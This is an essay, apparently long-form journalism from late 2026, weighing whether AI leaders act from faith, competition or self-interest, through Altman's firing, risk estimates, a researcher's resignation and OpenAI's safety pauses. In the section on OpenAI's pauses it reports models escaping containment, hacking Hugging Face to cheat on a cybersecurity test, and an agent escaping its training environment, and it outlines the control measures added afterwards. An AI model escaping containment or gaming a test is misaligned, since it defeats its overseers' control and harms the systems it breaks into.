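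The documents that have come out since Altman's firing are mostly about management. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the people involved. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Before these documents came out, his role could be read as that of a believer defending his faith against a businessman, because he had led the chants and burned the effigy. People online also asked "What did Ilya see?", on the theory that a frightening discovery had made him act.

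Toner gave similar reasons in a 2024 podcast. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board found that a breakdown of trust, rather than concern about safety or the pace of development, had caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Toner's complaint about safety processes also suggests that the loss of trust was not entirely separate from concern about safety, because a board that supervises a dangerous technology has a particular need for accurate information.

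Sutskever reversed himself within three days. He wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, and he signed a letter in which more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. He later testified that he had thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman's wife, whose wedding Sutskever had officiated, also pleaded with him in tears at the office.

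When executives told the board that it could not let OpenAI collapse, Toner reportedly answered that a collapse "would actually be consistent with the mission". She had a point, since the charter committed OpenAI to beneficial AGI and not to its own survival. She owned no shares, whereas most employees did and were about to sell some at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Many employees also liked and trusted Altman, but their financial incentive alone would lead us to expect the letter they wrote.

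Toner's belief about the company's purpose explains her position better than any incentive does, but it was not a belief about the end of history. Belief does not explain Sutskever's vote, for which he gave sufficient reasons in his testimony. It may partly explain his reversal, because someone who expected OpenAI's machine to bring humanity to nirvana would have been desperate to save the company, but so would a co-founder with friends and shares there. During the crisis, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which might have appealed to someone who cared only that careful people built AGI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea.

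Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company planned to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing before that. Greed alone is a poor explanation for this plan, although investors valued the company at $32 billion within a year, so acting on his beliefs did not require him to give up wealth. He has also been willing to change the plan. In November 2025 he told Patel that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, because people need to see how powerful it is before they take it seriously. He still hoped for an AI that cares about sentient life, a more cautious version of his earlier hope for an AI that would love humanity.

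### What leaders say about the odds

Several people who lead AI companies, or teams within them, have put a number on the chance of catastrophe.

| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind (2011) | Human extinction within a year of human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Elon Musk, xAI (2024) | AI ends humanity | 10% to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
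| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | AI kills everyone within a decade | Above 10% |

They were estimating different things, and none of them showed a calculation. Altman has been less specific, but he and Amodei both signed a 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Nobody in the table is sure of success, so faith has not made these people reckless by convincing them there is no risk. If the estimates are sincere, they accept the risk knowingly, and ordinary self-interest could be enough to explain why. Every figure except the top of Legg's range is below 33%, the break-even risk for someone who expects only 20 extra years of life. However, that calculation does not justify refusing to wait.

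Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave two reasons for building superintelligence in a May 2023 essay for OpenAI. They expected it to lead to "a much better world than what we can imagine today", and they thought that stopping it would be difficult and risky, and might require something like a global surveillance regime. The first reason is a millenarian hope, or close to one, but it supports building superintelligence at some point, not necessarily now, so the argument for building it now depends on the second.

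Anthropic's sober argument for taking part in AI development is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have companies that care about safety at the frontier. This argument would be more convincing if Anthropic accepted restrictions that its rivals did not. But *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a unilateral safety commitment in February 2026. We would expect competition to lead a company to do this whether it thought falling behind would make the world less safe or would be bad for the company.

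The reason Musk gave in 2024 was that the good outcome was more likely than the bad one and outweighed it. At a product launch in July 2025, he added that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." None of the four explanations fits this remark very well. The first is perhaps the closest, but a millenarian wants to see the end of history because it will be good.

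Musk also seems to have changed his mind about humanity's role. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (a boot loader is a small program that starts a larger one). *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes a recent post in which he called that role a good fate. If he meant it, he has come closer to successionism than the head of any other leading AI company. But he posts a great deal, and nobody has shown that the idea has affected a decision at xAI.

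Zhou also mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Without the rest of the presentation, readers cannot tell whether this was a goal, a warning or a joke.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he was two months short of owning any of his Anthropic shares, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He gave those up by leaving, but he still has shares in OpenAI.

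Coxon's most disputed claim is that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrases for the press and are more frightened in private. This conflicts with a popular theory that extinction talk is a sales technique, because executives would then sound more frightened in public than they are in private. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics think such talk makes the products seem all-powerful, and Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

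Nobody can check what Coxon heard in private, as Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) points out, but two senior colleagues publicly supported him within hours. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about what people at the company believe and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he considers the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising advanced models, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Senior staff usually own more shares, so if money were making people overlook the danger, they would probably be less worried than their juniors. But several of Anthropic's founders were worried about AI long before they were rich, so the pattern may only reflect who founded the company.

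Two of Coxon's critics, perhaps unintentionally, make his testimony more useful. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks the forecast is absurd but accepts that Coxon is in a position to describe common thinking at the two companies. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon feared AGI before he joined the companies and was part of an organised campaign. If Goertzel is right about the dates, Coxon spent three years building something he already thought might kill everyone. Coxon has said that he "definitely" regrets the work, and that it takes time to absorb such a risk emotionally.

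In an interview with Time, which The Bhutanese reposted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he described "this atmosphere of almost resignation" at work. Rather than expecting paradise, his colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible. Many of them now talk of "crunchtime" and "endgame", he told the Wall Street Journal in an article republished by To Vima. Both words can suggest the end times, but people also use "crunchtime" for deadlines and "endgame" for chess.

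Coxon also says that OpenAI has many more people who are there just for the money or haven't thought about the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understand the danger and race because they expect somebody less responsible to get there first. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up. But he told Mills that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that this can help justify pressing ahead.

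That remark is the best evidence in his account that belief affects decisions. A company has to worry about its rivals, but if its staff overestimate how close or how careless those rivals are, they will accept more danger than the competition requires. Hope for a golden age has little to do with that choice. Belief in a coming catastrophe doesn't determine what someone will do either, since Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger and only one of them left.

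### OpenAI's pauses

The companies have sometimes slowed development over safety concerns. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the systems meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited this incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI tightened its security and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

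OpenAI released Astra 16 days later, so the pause does not seem to have cost it much in sales.

The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. Altman and Brockman later said that this came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Twelve days is a meaningful delay in such a fast-moving industry. But the pause may have hurt OpenAI less than it appears, because the company was short of computing power and could use the idle training hardware to serve customers. Earlier in September, high demand for Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

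OpenAI was also under a lot of political pressure. When it announced the August pause, Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI had become a central issue in the November midterm elections, partly because of electricity bills and jobs.

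The timing suggests that pressure was not the whole explanation. More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post, and at a staff meeting that week Altman discussed pausing jointly with rivals. But OpenAI did not stop training until another agent had escaped. Both pauses followed containment failures. Still, an escaped agent is a bigger legal and political problem when senators are already angry, so in a calmer year OpenAI might have paused more quietly or not at all.

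The pauses are evidence against blind faith, because leaders certain of success would not have paused even for 12 days. They are little evidence for or against millenarian hopes, since leaders who held such hopes but had some doubt about the odds could well have paused too. The pauses fit the sober explanation, and also the ordinary caution of any company whose product has just broken into another company.

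On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and monitoring automatically stops a job if the model gets online anyway. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). These rules resemble those of a chemical plant, but they do show that the company expects its models to try to escape again.

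### A limit on superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future.

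If Altman and Brockman mean this, they have put a condition on the golden age that someone who believed AI would bring salvation would find hard to accept, since millenarians do not usually offer to forgo the golden age they expect. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman had also told the New York Times on 18 November that he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea".

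However, the offer has not yet required them to give anything up. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the same post, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Pachocki had proposed using it the week before and had published OpenAI's scores. A number makes a promise easier to check, but perplexity is an odd way to compare AI with people, because language models have been better than people at predicting text for years. A company could also make its AI more capable without changing the score, for example by giving the same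 model better tools or running thousands of copies as a team.

Competition explains the proposal best. A company in the lead would be expected to accept a limit if it binds everyone, and Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules. Financial interest would also explain it, since a ceiling on capability would suit a company already near the top. Axios reports that critics suspect both OpenAI and Anthropic of inviting regulation that would favour them. The new Congress might explain the timing, but the midterm campaign can't, because the election had been over for nearly four weeks.

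The proposal shows a change in what OpenAI's leaders say is possible. In 2023 they wrote that stopping superintelligence might require global surveillance. OpenAI now says it will work for international rules on "when and how development should slow or stop". Amodei has moved in a similar direction. In January he called a halt untenable, but he has since signed the statement in favour of a coordinated brake. People who regarded AGI as destiny would have had no reason to change their position as incidents accumulated and rivals became more willing to talk. A real test will come if the companies are offered a limit with inspections and penalties, because a leader who mainly fears the competition should accept it, while a millenarian should look for a reason to refuse.

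### Who can contradict them?

A small group that believes it is deciding the future of humanity can easily discount outsiders who disagree, because they have not seen the latest models and do not seem to understand the stakes. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) argues that this problem extends well beyond the companies. The same Bay Area subculture, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, supplies staff to AI companies, the institutes that check their work, and the charities that fund AI safety research.

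Duncan describes a ritual called the Secular Solstice, held in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. Nearly 500 people attended, including employees of organisations that build AI or try to contain it. A choir sang and the chandeliers went out one by one. At the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The evening was more openly religious in form than OpenAI's chants, and much gloomier. It shows that people who build AI and people who want to stop them can share a community and a picture of the future.

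People who all believe that AGI is near and that rivals are dangerous may be right. They are well placed to notice a weak safety plan, but they would have trouble noticing if AGI were further off, or rivals less dangerous, than they assume.

OpenAI's directors had the clearest legal right to contradict its chief executive, but Toner and McCauley lost their seats for using it in November 2023, and Sutskever lost his too. After he and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI broke up the long-term safety team they had led. It had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on that team, in April. He says this was partly because he had sent the board a memo about weak security, while OpenAI said he had leaked information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left the same month and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his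 family's wealth as a result. OpenAI let him keep them after the press reported on these agreements.

Dissidents from AI companies have mostly done rather well, whereas people who leave a sect often lose their friends and their living. Leike went to Anthropic, Sutskever raised billions of dollars, and Kokotajlo runs a well-known forecasting group that Coxon now wants to imitate. The worst attacks on Coxon seem to have come from outside Anthropic, including from Musk, who called the affair a psy-op. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with Coxon while they still worked at Anthropic.

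The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses the people who would have complained. OpenAI lost many of its most worried staff to Anthropic in this way. Coxon describes people at OpenAI as guarded about the risks, which may be a result of these departures, though he blames leaks for some of it. At Anthropic, he found that people debated the risks openly, but the work continued despite their worries. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar warnings since 2023 from people more senior than Coxon, and the companies they warned about are still developing AI.

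Outside advisers can't stop the work either. The religious scholars Anthropic consulted could only offer advice, and the United States has no federal law regulating AI development. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal it was "kind of insane" that some engineers in San Francisco make such decisions on their laptops.

OpenAI's leaders have said for years that they should not make these decisions alone. In 2023 they wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. OpenAI then paid for small experiments in public consultation. In the November 2026 proposal, Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but society still has no mechanism for telling them to stop.
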